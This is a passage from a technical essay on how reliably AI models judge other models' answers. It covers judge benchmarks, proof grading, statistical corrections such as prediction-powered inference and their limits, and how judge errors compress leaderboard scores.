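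4. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right response with a wrong one.

Because one model wrote both responses, the judge can't just pick the one that sounds like it came from a better model. The model that wrote them can also answer the question correctly, so its wrong response is rarely absurd. This method produced 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

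Each judge saw every pair of responses twice, once in each order. It scored a point if it chose the right response both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked only which response it preferred, and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the ordinary chat models, at 64.3%, though models that reason at length soon scored much higher.

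The paper compares these scores with 50% for random guessing, which is the right figure for a judge that guesses once per pair and sticks to its guess. A judge that guessed afresh each time would choose the right response twice in a row on only 25% of pairs. So GPT-4o got some information from reading the responses, but it could reliably identify the right one in only about half the pairs.

These pairs were bound to be hard for GPT-4o, since the developers selected questions that it answers inconsistently. They therefore made a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own, which suggests that a model is especially bad at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 56.6% on the first set to 53.9% on Claude's pairs. The paper infers that a stronger model's answers are harder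 to tell apart, but this is weak evidence because the drop amounts to only about seven pairs and the second set has a larger share of knowledge questions, which were GPT-4o's worst category.

The developers also had four models solve the questions themselves. The table gives the percentage each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly:

| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
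|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved, and the paper concludes that the two abilities are closely linked. But the link is much weaker within a subject. All four models were better at judging than solving in maths, and the reverse was true in coding. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but reliably picked the working program in only 64% of pairs. A model that writes its own program can choose an approach it handles well. To judge, it has to trace two unfamiliar programs and find an input that makes one of them fail, which is probably harder. There were only 42 coding questions, but every model showed the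 same pattern.

### Why agreement with people had hidden the problem

GPT-4's 85% agreement with human experts on MT-Bench is well above GPT-4o's scores on *JudgeBench*, because many of the MT-Bench pairs weren't close and because MT-Bench counts a verdict as correct if people share it. *JudgeBench* argues that crowdworkers with little time can't check a difficult proof or program, and may choose the answer that is longer or seems more plausible. A judge that makes the same mistake gets credit for agreeing with them. Suppose people always choose the more polished of two answers, and polish has nothing to do with correctness. A judge that also chooses by polish will agree with people 100% of the time but be right only half the time.

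A benchmark can overstate a judge's ability even when it doesn't rely on human preferences. RewardBench, an older benchmark, includes maths and code pairs with objectively right answers, and the best models score up to 97% on them. The *JudgeBench* paper suggests this may be because developers often train judging models on the same data. The top models trained for judging scored only 64% on *JudgeBench*.

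### Answers that are only partly wrong

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared how well judges detect different kinds of mistake. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and judges marked the answers using reference answers. The ground truth was unusually clear, with individual human markers agreeing with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

The researchers then sorted 900 answers from a small Llama model by type of mistake. The table shows what share of each type the two best judges rejected. The examples are answers to a question about the five monarchs of the House of Tudor.

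| Mistake | Example | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many names | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few names | Some monarchs missing | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" | 33.9% | 23.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo failed to reject fewer than 2% of the answers that named the wrong thing, but about 66% of those that weren't specific enough. Some of this difference may come from the judge's standards, since a judge could notice that "Edward" is incomplete and still accept it. The study shows that judges are less likely to reject partial mistakes, but because the answers came from a weak model, it doesn't show how often strong models make them.

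Judges also tended to accept answers when in doubt. Thakur and colleagues modelled each judge as giving the correct verdict on some answers and guessing on the rest. By this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 69% of the answers it guessed on and Llama 3 70B accepted 90%. A judge that does this will accept most of the wrong answers it is unsure about.

### When both answers are right

If two policies make independent mistakes, both are right on 36% of questions when each is right 60% of the time, and on 90% when each is right 95% of the time. When both answers are right, the judge can choose between them only by comparing something other than the result, such as how well each answer supports it.

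Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that a judge's instructions can stop it from making this comparison. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right result but one left out a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people examined each pair, and both preferred the complete answer in 91. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

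The researchers were trying to correct a different fault, the judges' preference for answers with source labels and citation marks even when the content was the same. They wrote increasingly strict instructions to ignore these features. The instructions worked, and the judges still chose correct answers over clearly wrong ones at least 93% of the time. A developer who checked only those two results would think the problem was solved.

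But the judges also often stopped distinguishing complete answers from incomplete ones. With plain instructions, Claude and GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. Told to put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%, and they called all the other pairs ties. Under the strictest instructions, a stress test that required ties, the rates fell to 11% for Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.5.

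A tie is the right verdict when two answers differ only in their citation marks. It is also reasonable when one answer is only slightly more specific, because people mostly called those pairs ties too. But when one answer lacks a step that people agree it needs, a tie misses a real difference. The share of ties alone doesn't show how many are of each kind.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by judging in two stages. The judge first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its result, its support and anything missing, then compared the two records. With this method, the three judges chose the complete answer 97–100% of the time, using about four times as many tokens. The first stage may do part of the judging, since it notes what is missing. Either way, these judges could detect the difference but their instructions had kept them from acting on it, so a tie doesn't always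 mean the judge is too weak.

### Grading long proofs

One mistake in a long proof can invalidate everything that depends on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Retraction Watch attributed the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

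*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence on AI grading of proofs. Thirteen experts, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 competition proofs by six models as right or wrong. When two experts marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts.

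Only 36% of the test proofs were right, so a judge that rejected all of them would have agreed with the experts 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse, at 61.4%. GPT-5 disagreed with the experts on about 31 proofs, so it missed errors in at most 17% of the roughly 187 flawed proofs. For Qwen3-235B, which agreed with the experts 81.8% of the time, the limit is 28%.

The experts made mistakes too, each about 5% of the time by Dekoninck and colleagues' estimate. When two experts disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked an error. For much of the project, the experts also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. The researchers found no sign that this biased the verdicts, but an error that both the expert and o4-mini overlooked would still be in the ground truth.

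GPT-5 was newer than all six models whose proofs it marked, so its result is little evidence about weaker judges. Qwen3-235B's results are more informative, because it was clearly worse at writing proofs than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. It correctly judged 80.0% of Gemini's proofs, 81.9% of o4-mini's and 84.4% of its own. These differences are small and, with so few proofs per model, could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 all did worst on their own proofs. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three models in this comparison. Claude similarly had trouble judging its own answers on *JudgeBench*.

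*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors in them, such as applying a lemma without justification. This gave 48 proofs, which experts marked from 0 to 7. Agreement was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. Two experts reached 0.76. With ordinary prompting, no AI judge reached 0.70 even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without either aid was 0.53.

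The judges' average marks show how much they overlooked or forgave. All the judges in this table had the reference solution and the marking scheme:

| Judge | Agreement | Average mark compared with experts | Agreement with MABGrader | Average mark with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
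| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four judges were too generous, and Kimi-K2.5 gave on average over two marks too many out of seven. Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to improve the grading. The model writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly picks one justification and rates how fair it is, mostly choosing those that have rated well so far or that it has seldom considered. This helped Gemini and Qwen a good deal, and more than a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts did. However, MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a new theorem.

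The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap between their results. Marking a proof right or wrong is easier than choosing among eight marks. The flawed proofs in the Open Proof Corpus were real attempts by 2025 models, and many may have had large, obvious errors. Ospanov and colleagues planted each error in an expert solution, so the rest of the proof was sound. That may be closer to how a very strong policy fails, although people chose the errors and a model might make different ones.

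A reference solution also seems to help less with proofs than with short answers. When Dekoninck and colleagues showed the judges the correct solution, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and no judge gained more than 4.7 points. This is probably because a proof can take a different approach from the reference, and knowing one valid proof doesn't reveal the error in a different one. Ospanov and colleagues found a modest gain from adding a reference and a marking scheme together, but some small models did worse with them.

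A reference solution can even lead a grader to mark down a good proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader with experts on 840 olympiad solutions by 14 models. The grader's marks correlated highly with the experts', but it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. The second fault will matter more if stronger policies find more unusual proofs. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better grading from a multi-step procedure that uses several reference solutions. Having several should make it more likely that one resembles the proof being graded.

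Sometimes the judge finds the error and gives a high mark anyway. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judges of university-level proofs that pointed out a fatal algebraic error or a missing assumption, then awarded generous partial credit. Clearer rules about how many marks to deduct for each error might fix this, but better error detection wouldn't.

An AI judge and human experts can give a model nearly the same total score but disagree about which proofs are right. In *GTBench* (2026), which tests graduate-level graph theory, GPT-5's accuracy was 82% according to the AI judge and 81% according to human experts. But in the reported comparisons between the judge and one expert, agreement on individual answers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 to 0.52. On one topic they also disagreed about the main type of error, and *GTBench* suggests that the judge may have trouble with subtle mistakes in definitions.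 The experts also disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.77.

### Giving each judge one thing to look for

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) got better results by dividing up the judge's work. Their benchmark, IneqMath, turns inequality proofs into problems with a definite final answer, such as the largest constant for which an inequality holds. The answer is easy to check, but a model can reach it by bad reasoning, so the steps need judging too.

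They first asked a single model to judge whole solutions, looking for four common flaws as well as a wrong answer. On 80 solutions that people had already labelled, its verdicts agreed poorly with theirs. The researchers then gave each flaw to a separate judge:

| What the judge looks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A general claim based only on particular numbers | 91% |
| Missing or unjustified steps | 96% |
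| Rounded numbers where the proof needs exact ones | 96% |
| Arithmetic mistakes | 71% |

A solution passes only if its final answer is right and none of the four judges finds a flaw. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6% of its solutions passed.

The arithmetic judge did worst, although it only picks out the calculations and rewrites them as computer code, which a program then runs. This should catch an error like 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 as long as the model copies the sum correctly, so the judge's mistakes presumably come from finding and translating the calculations.

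The comparison with the single judge isn't quite fair, because the single judge had to get the whole verdict right, while each accuracy in the table covers only one flaw. If the four judges' mistakes were independent, all four would be right on only about 60% of solutions. (The overall verdict can still be right when one of them is wrong, for example if another judge correctly finds a flaw.) The four judges also look only for flaws that the researchers had seen often in earlier solutions. A stronger policy's solutions may have different flaws, which someone would then have to notice and write new judges for.

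Another way to divide the work is to judge every step separately. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from current mathematical research, includes a version of this in which a proof counts as correct only if the judge approves each step. False alarms add up, however. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject about a third of correct 40-step proofs. To reject only 4% of them, it would have to object to just one correct step in a thousand, while still catching real errors.

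## How many ground-truth labels a weaker judge can replace

Developers who don't trust a judge can still use its verdicts. Experts label a sample of the policy's answers, and the developers measure the judge's mistakes on that sample and use them to correct its score for the rest. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the policy, this method can save at most half of the expert labelling, and it often saved much less in their experiments. Researchers in 2026 have tried to save more, for example by reusing what they learned about the judge on earlier models.

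### How a judge's mistakes distort a score

Three numbers describe how a judge grades a policy: the policy's true score b, and the judge's true positive rate p and true negative rate q on that policy's answers. Together they give the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. If the bias were the same for every policy, the ranking would still be correct, but p and q can differ from one policy to the next.

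In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the judge got 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and each policy got the same 80 right plus some others. The judge shares every mistake the policy makes, so q is 0:

| True score (b) | True positive rate (p) | True negative rate (q) | Judge bias | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80/85 = 94% | 0% | +10 points | 95% |
| 95% | 80/95 = 84% | 0% | −10 points | 85% |

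The reported score is always 180% minus the true score, so each point a policy gains costs it a point.

In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which Llama 3 70B itself gets 79% of the questions right. The models' ranking changed a great deal but did not reverse.

A judge's effect on a ranking depends on the pattern of its mistakes as well as their number. In a simulation by the same researchers, a judge that made random errors and was right only 60% of the time kept the ranking almost intact. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can misstate a policy's score by up to 15 points in either direction. It could put two policies in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so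 guaranteeing the right order from agreement alone would require a rate above 99%.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap verdicts with a few true labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated score = (average verdict on the unlabelled answers) + (average of truth minus verdict on the labelled answers)

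where a right or accepted answer counts as 1 and a wrong or rejected one as 0. The second part estimates the judge bias and removes it.

Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time, and the judge has p = 0.88 and q = 0.58. It agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 85% of answers. Experts label 1,000 answers and the judge grades another 100,000:

1. The judge accepts 83.4% of the unlabelled answers.
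2. In a typical labelled sample, 900 answers are right and the judge accepts 834, so it understates the score by 6.6 points.
3. The corrected score is 83.4% + 6.6% = 90%.

The estimate is right on average, but it can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. The correction still uses 1,000 labels, and this judge makes 150 mistakes per 1,000 answers while the policy makes only 100. This adds enough noise that 1,000 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 620 labels without it.

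A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the verdicts less weight. It starts from the experts' labels and uses the judge to adjust for whether the labelled answers were easier or harder than average. In the example, the best weight is about 0.3. Suppose only 880 of the 1,000 labelled answers are right, and the judge accepts 820 of them, or 82%. It accepts 83.4% of the other answers, 1.4 points more, so the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average. PPI++ therefore raises the estimate from 88% to 88 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 88.4%.

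With an unlimited supply of verdicts, the labels do the work of

1 / (1 − r²)

times as many, where r is the correlation between verdict and truth. If a is the share of answers the judge accepts, then

r² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (a(1 − a))

In the example, r² is about 0.14 and the gain is 1.16, so 1,000 labels used with the judge give the same precision as about 1,160 labels alone. The margin of error shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.7.

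Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better if all it has is the labels and the verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and found that PPI++ and two others, one of them maximum likelihood, become equally precise in large samples. A developer who wants a larger gain therefore needs a judge whose verdicts track the truth more closely, because a better formula of this kind won't add much.

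High agreement with the ground truth doesn't guarantee that a judge's verdicts can replace any labels. If a policy answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts a random 90% of its answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has zero bias, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. The developer can't use the lack of bias either, because finding out that the bias is zero takes as many labels as measuring the policy's score directly.

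### Why the gain is at most two

The main theorem applies when the judge's agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the policy's true score. In that case r² is at most one half, so combining the judge's scores with ground-truth labels gives an estimate no more precise than twice as many labels would give without the judge.

The proof in the paper is a long calculation, but counting shows why the limit exists. The verdicts sort the answers into an accepted group and a rejected group. They help to the extent that each group is more uniform than the whole. Statisticians measure how mixed a group is by its variance, the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is greatest when half are right. The last column below multiplies this by the size of the group:

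| Group | Right | Wrong | Variance × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 900 | 100 | 90 |
| Accepted by the judge in the example | 792 | 42 | 39.9 |
| Rejected by the judge in the example | 108 | 58 | 37.7 |
| Accepted by the best judge the theorem covers | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the best judge the theorem covers | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The judge in the example reduces the total from 90 to 77.6, which gives the gain of 1.16 (90/77.6). The reduction isn't larger because most of the answers the judge rejects are right.

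A judge covered by the theorem agrees with the truth on at most 90% of answers, so it makes at least 100 mistakes. Its mistakes do the least harm if it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Even then, a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The total falls from 90 to 50, for a gain of 1.8. In general, the gain is at most 2b, which approaches two as the policy's accuracy b approaches 100%.

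A judge that makes as many mistakes as the policy is little help in estimating how many mistakes the policy makes. The gain is even smaller if the judge misses errors, as judges of strong policies tend to. If the policy is right whenever the judge is, as in the ranking example, the gain on yes-or-no questions can't exceed 1.125. In that example, it is less than 1.01 for both policies.

The theorem also implies that a judge would have to agree with the truth about 99.5% of the time for 100 labels to be as useful as 1,000 on a policy that is right 95% of the time.

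### The gains in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on existing benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged six models. The gain was below two, often far below, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, although the theorem doesn't apply in that case.

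These MMLU judges never saw the policy's answer. Their own answers served as the answer key, so the experiment can't show how much better a judge does when it checks an answer it didn't think of. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 did read and compare the answers, and experts' preferences served as the ground truth. The gain was close to two for some of the six models but below two for all of them. This fits GPT-4's 85% agreement with the experts. If a model wins half its contests and the judge's errors are balanced, 85% agreement gives an r² of 0.49 and so a gain of 1.96.

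On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gain was below two even when the strongest of the models judged the weakest.

The gain rose for every model judged when Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that each MMLU answer was right instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. It did not exceed two for GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were only slightly weaker than the judge, or for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger.

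*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the gain with much newer judges. The policies were 35 coding agents that had each tried to fix 250 problems reported in real software projects, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol read each problem and proposed fix, then judged whether the fix worked. The projects' own tests provided the ground-truth labels. A second dataset, AgentRewardBench, contains experts' verdicts on agents that carry out tasks on websites.

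| Data | Best gain for one agent's score | Best gain for the difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Websites | 1.64 | 1.30 |

The second column matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a new version. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks on which they differ can show which is better, and the judge has to get both verdicts right on those. With 80 labelled coding tasks, using the judges narrowed the 95% interval for the difference between versions from 14.9 points to 14.2, but the simple, unweighted method widened it to 19.8.

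These gains are small because the judges weren't accurate enough. An outdated judge isn't the cause, since GPT-6 Sol is newer than the GPT-5 models behind several of the agents. GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 40% of the fixes that failed the tests and rejected 22% of those that passed. At those rates, it would agree with the tests on about 72% of fixes by an agent that solves 65% of the problems. That is above the theorem's limit for a weaker judge, but the gain would still be only about 1.17.

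### Ways round the limit

The theorem doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the task, because the judge's agreement can then exceed the policy's score. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the policy solved five times as many puzzles as the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. If the judge was equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its macro-F1 without help implies a gain of about 1.25. With a critique, the implied gain rises to about 2.7, which exceeds the theorem's limit.

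It could do so partly because the policy still failed more than a third of the puzzles. If the policy solved 95% of them and the judge still classified 90% of right and wrong answers correctly, the gain would fall to about 1.3. Most of the judge's rejections would then be mistakes, so even an accurate judge saves fewer labels as the policy improves.

Another possibility is to split the questions into groups and correct the judge separately in each, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects in MMLU:

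| Judge | Policy | Subjects with a gain above two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude (stronger) | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (stronger) | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 (weaker) | 6 of 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (weaker) | 1 of 57 |

The gain was larger in most subjects than on the exam as a whole, so splitting the exam by subject may be worthwhile. However, no weaker judge exceeded the limit in any subject.

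Developers can also choose which answers to label. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which is about a software library for prediction-powered inference, describes variants that choose answers using the judge's uncertainty or weigh the cost of a label against the cost of a verdict. The theorem assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from choosing them. But when Li labelled more of the coding tasks on which the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed, the interval was slightly wider than with random sampling.

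Training a model to judge could help where training data is plentiful. But the best judges trained this way scored only 64% on *JudgeBench*. A judge with that accuracy on evenly balanced pairs has an r² of about 0.08, so it would add less than a tenth to the value of the labels. Training also uses labels, which reduces the saving unless someone has already collected them for another purpose.

A gain of less than two can still be useful. If an expert takes an hour to check an answer, a gain of 1.16 on 1,000 labels saves 160 hours of expert time, and the verdicts may cost very little. But the developer still needs hundreds of labels for each new policy.

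### Reusing a correction on the next model

Most of these labels go on measuring how the judge treats one particular policy. If the judge's error rates were the same for every policy, developers could measure them once and then correct the scores of all later models without new labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, works this way:

corrected score = (reported score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

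In the earlier example this gives the correct answer, (0.834 + 0.58 − 1) / 0.46 = 90%. Now suppose the next model is right 92% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers but rejects only 40% of its wrong ones. The reported score is 87.6%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 99.1%, so a two-point improvement looks like a nine-point one. The formula divides by p + q − 1, which is smaller for a worse judge, so the same change in the judge's behaviour causes a larger error.

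Li tested this with three judges on 20 pairs of successive coding agents. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the difference between the two versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with error rates from the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the less capable half. This supports the selection argument, that stronger policies' errors are harder to spot. The tests are imperfect, so some fixes that failed them may have been good, but the association with agents' ability hardly changed when Li used another AI model to estimate how often the tests were wrong.

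A judge's error rates can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. GPT-6 Sol judged conversations between customers and two customer-service agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a retail setting, it rated GPT-4o's success rate 17.8 points higher than Claude's, but GPT-4o's actual rate was 9 points lower. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn. The written rules forbade this, but the benchmark checked only whether the agent had made the right changes to a database. GPT-6 Sol was applying a stricter standard than the benchmark. A correction based on GPT-4o's conversations would have missed the problem, because GPT-4o rarely broke this rule.

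In Fiedler's biology test, correcting with shared error rates made a wrong ranking worse. The correction also failed on maths questions, where Gemma 3 was only 0.3 points ahead of the other policy and the judges seemed to treat the two alike. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels for each policy put Gemma less than a point behind, with intervals that included the true difference. On biology, PPI++ got the order right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead when the real lead was under five.

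Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's error rates on the two policies before sharing a correction between them. This comparison requires labels for both policies, which reduces the number of labels saved. The maths result also shows that passing the check isn't enough to justify sharing the correction.

Chen and colleagues found that the Rogan–Gladen correction is also less precise than PPI++ when the rates do come from the right policy. They used both methods to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

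### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the judge's error rates are known exactly, the gain is 1 + (N/n)r², where N is the number of unlabelled verdicts and n the number of labels. This gain has no upper limit. In the running example, with 100,000 verdicts, 1,000 labels would be equivalent to almost 15,000, instead of 1,160. So the limit of two comes mostly from having to learn the judge's error rates on each new policy.

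But if the assumed rates are wrong, collecting more verdicts won't remove the error. If the judge rejected 48% of the wrong answers instead of the assumed 58%, the estimate would be off by about two points, more than the margin of error from the 1,000 labels alone.

Shen and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. They use the labels to set a plausible range for each error rate, then find the score and rates within those ranges that best fit all the data (a form of maximum likelihood). This adds a small bias but reduces noise, so the method can beat the limit on unbiased methods. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, which is like having 10% more labels. Applying it separately to answers on which the judge was more and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%, like having 43% more labels.

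The improvement was largest when labels were scarce. With enough labels, ordinary maximum likelihood can overtake the method, because more labels keep reducing its error but don't reduce any bias remaining in the method. The main experiments used judges larger than the policies, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca 7B, so they don't show how well the method works with a weaker judge.

### What more comparisons can't reveal

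Some developers hope to do without ground-truth labels by collecting many pairwise verdicts and correcting statistically for known biases, such as a preference for elaborate answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that verdicts alone aren't enough to make this correction.

Suppose policy A writes elaborate answers, policy B writes plain ones, and the judge usually prefers A's. A's answers may be better, or the judge may like elaboration. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts can't show which is right. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real judges, finding that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which explanation was right. Software that reports a "debiased" score relies on an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated.

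The assumption held in a test designed so that elaborate answers were no better than plain ones. There, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. It made no difference to most of the leading models, which already found all of them. But on real summaries, where people rated the longer ones higher, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

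One remedy is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Any consistent preference between the two must come from the style, so the developer can measure it without labels. This works only for features that can be changed without changing the quality. The method doesn't help with errors that a weaker judge fails to see, because nobody can make a proof's error subtler while keeping the proof otherwise equally good.

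The other remedy is to use a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. With ten or more labelled comparisons, this check let through no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials for each sample size, though it often blocked useful ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rankings that people and a judge build together over time. People have to keep labelling some of the comparisons for the ranking to stay reliable, unless the judge is perfect, in which case the share they label could fall towards zero.

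## What happens to leaderboards when models pass their judge

A leaderboard should show which models are better and by how much. A judge that makes mistakes can narrow the gaps between scores, and if it marks some models more harshly than others, it can also change their order. But scores can also bunch near the top for reasons unrelated to the judge, so readers need to know how to tell the causes apart.

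### How a weak judge squeezes scores together

In the earlier example, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones turns true scores of 80% and 90% into 88% and 91.5%. If p is the judge's true positive rate and q is its true negative rate, every difference between true scores is multiplied by p + q − 1, which is 0.35 here. Every score on the leaderboard therefore falls between 60%, for a model that gets everything wrong, and 95%, for a perfect model.

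If a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and both rates are the same for every model, it still ranks the models correctly. The gaps between their scores shrink, but a longer test can make up for that. For example, suppose two models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% receive scores of 88% and 91.5%. Telling them apart with the usual 95% confidence takes about 575 questions, compared with about 100 for a perfect judge.

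The rates may differ between the models, though. Suppose the judge rejects 60% of the weaker model's errors but only 20% of the stronger model's, which are harder to spot. The reported scores are then 84% and 93.5%, and the lead is 9.5 points, close to the true 10. The leaderboard still separates the models well, even though the judge misses most of the leader's errors. The spread of scores therefore can't prove that a judge is good or bad.

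### Other reasons why scores bunch

| Why the scores bunch | Example | What would spread them out |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes mistakes | True scores of 80% and 90% become 88% and 91.5% | A more accurate judge |
| The questions are too easy (ordinary saturation) | Two models really do solve 98% and 99% | Harder questions |
| Some questions are faulty | A wrong answer key on 6% of questions holds a perfect model to 94% | Repairing or removing the questions |
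| The baseline is too weak | Two models beat an old model 95% and 97% of the time | A newer baseline |

The last row applies to leaderboards that compare every model with the same fixed opponent, called the baseline. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons. Against a baseline as good as B, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%. Against an old baseline that B beats 95% of the time, A would win about 96.6% of the time, according to the formula behind Elo ratings. A's lead therefore shrinks from ten points to less than two, even with a perfect judge.

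Where win rates level off can help identify the cause. If they crowd together just below 100%, the baseline is probably too weak. Win rates that stop rising well below that may be limited by the judge's errors. For example, a judge that picks the worse answer 10% of the time, at random, gives a model a 90% win rate even if all its answers are better than the baseline's.

### Two judges, two winners

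Ballon and colleagues compared two judges on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. A mathematician first reviewed every problem twice and removed 247. Some relied on a missing picture, and others asked for a proof or an estimate, which a judge can't mark by comparing a final answer with the answer key. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181.

Both judges saw the reference answers. One was Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model that the Omni-MATH team trained for this job, and the other was GPT-5 mini.

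| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
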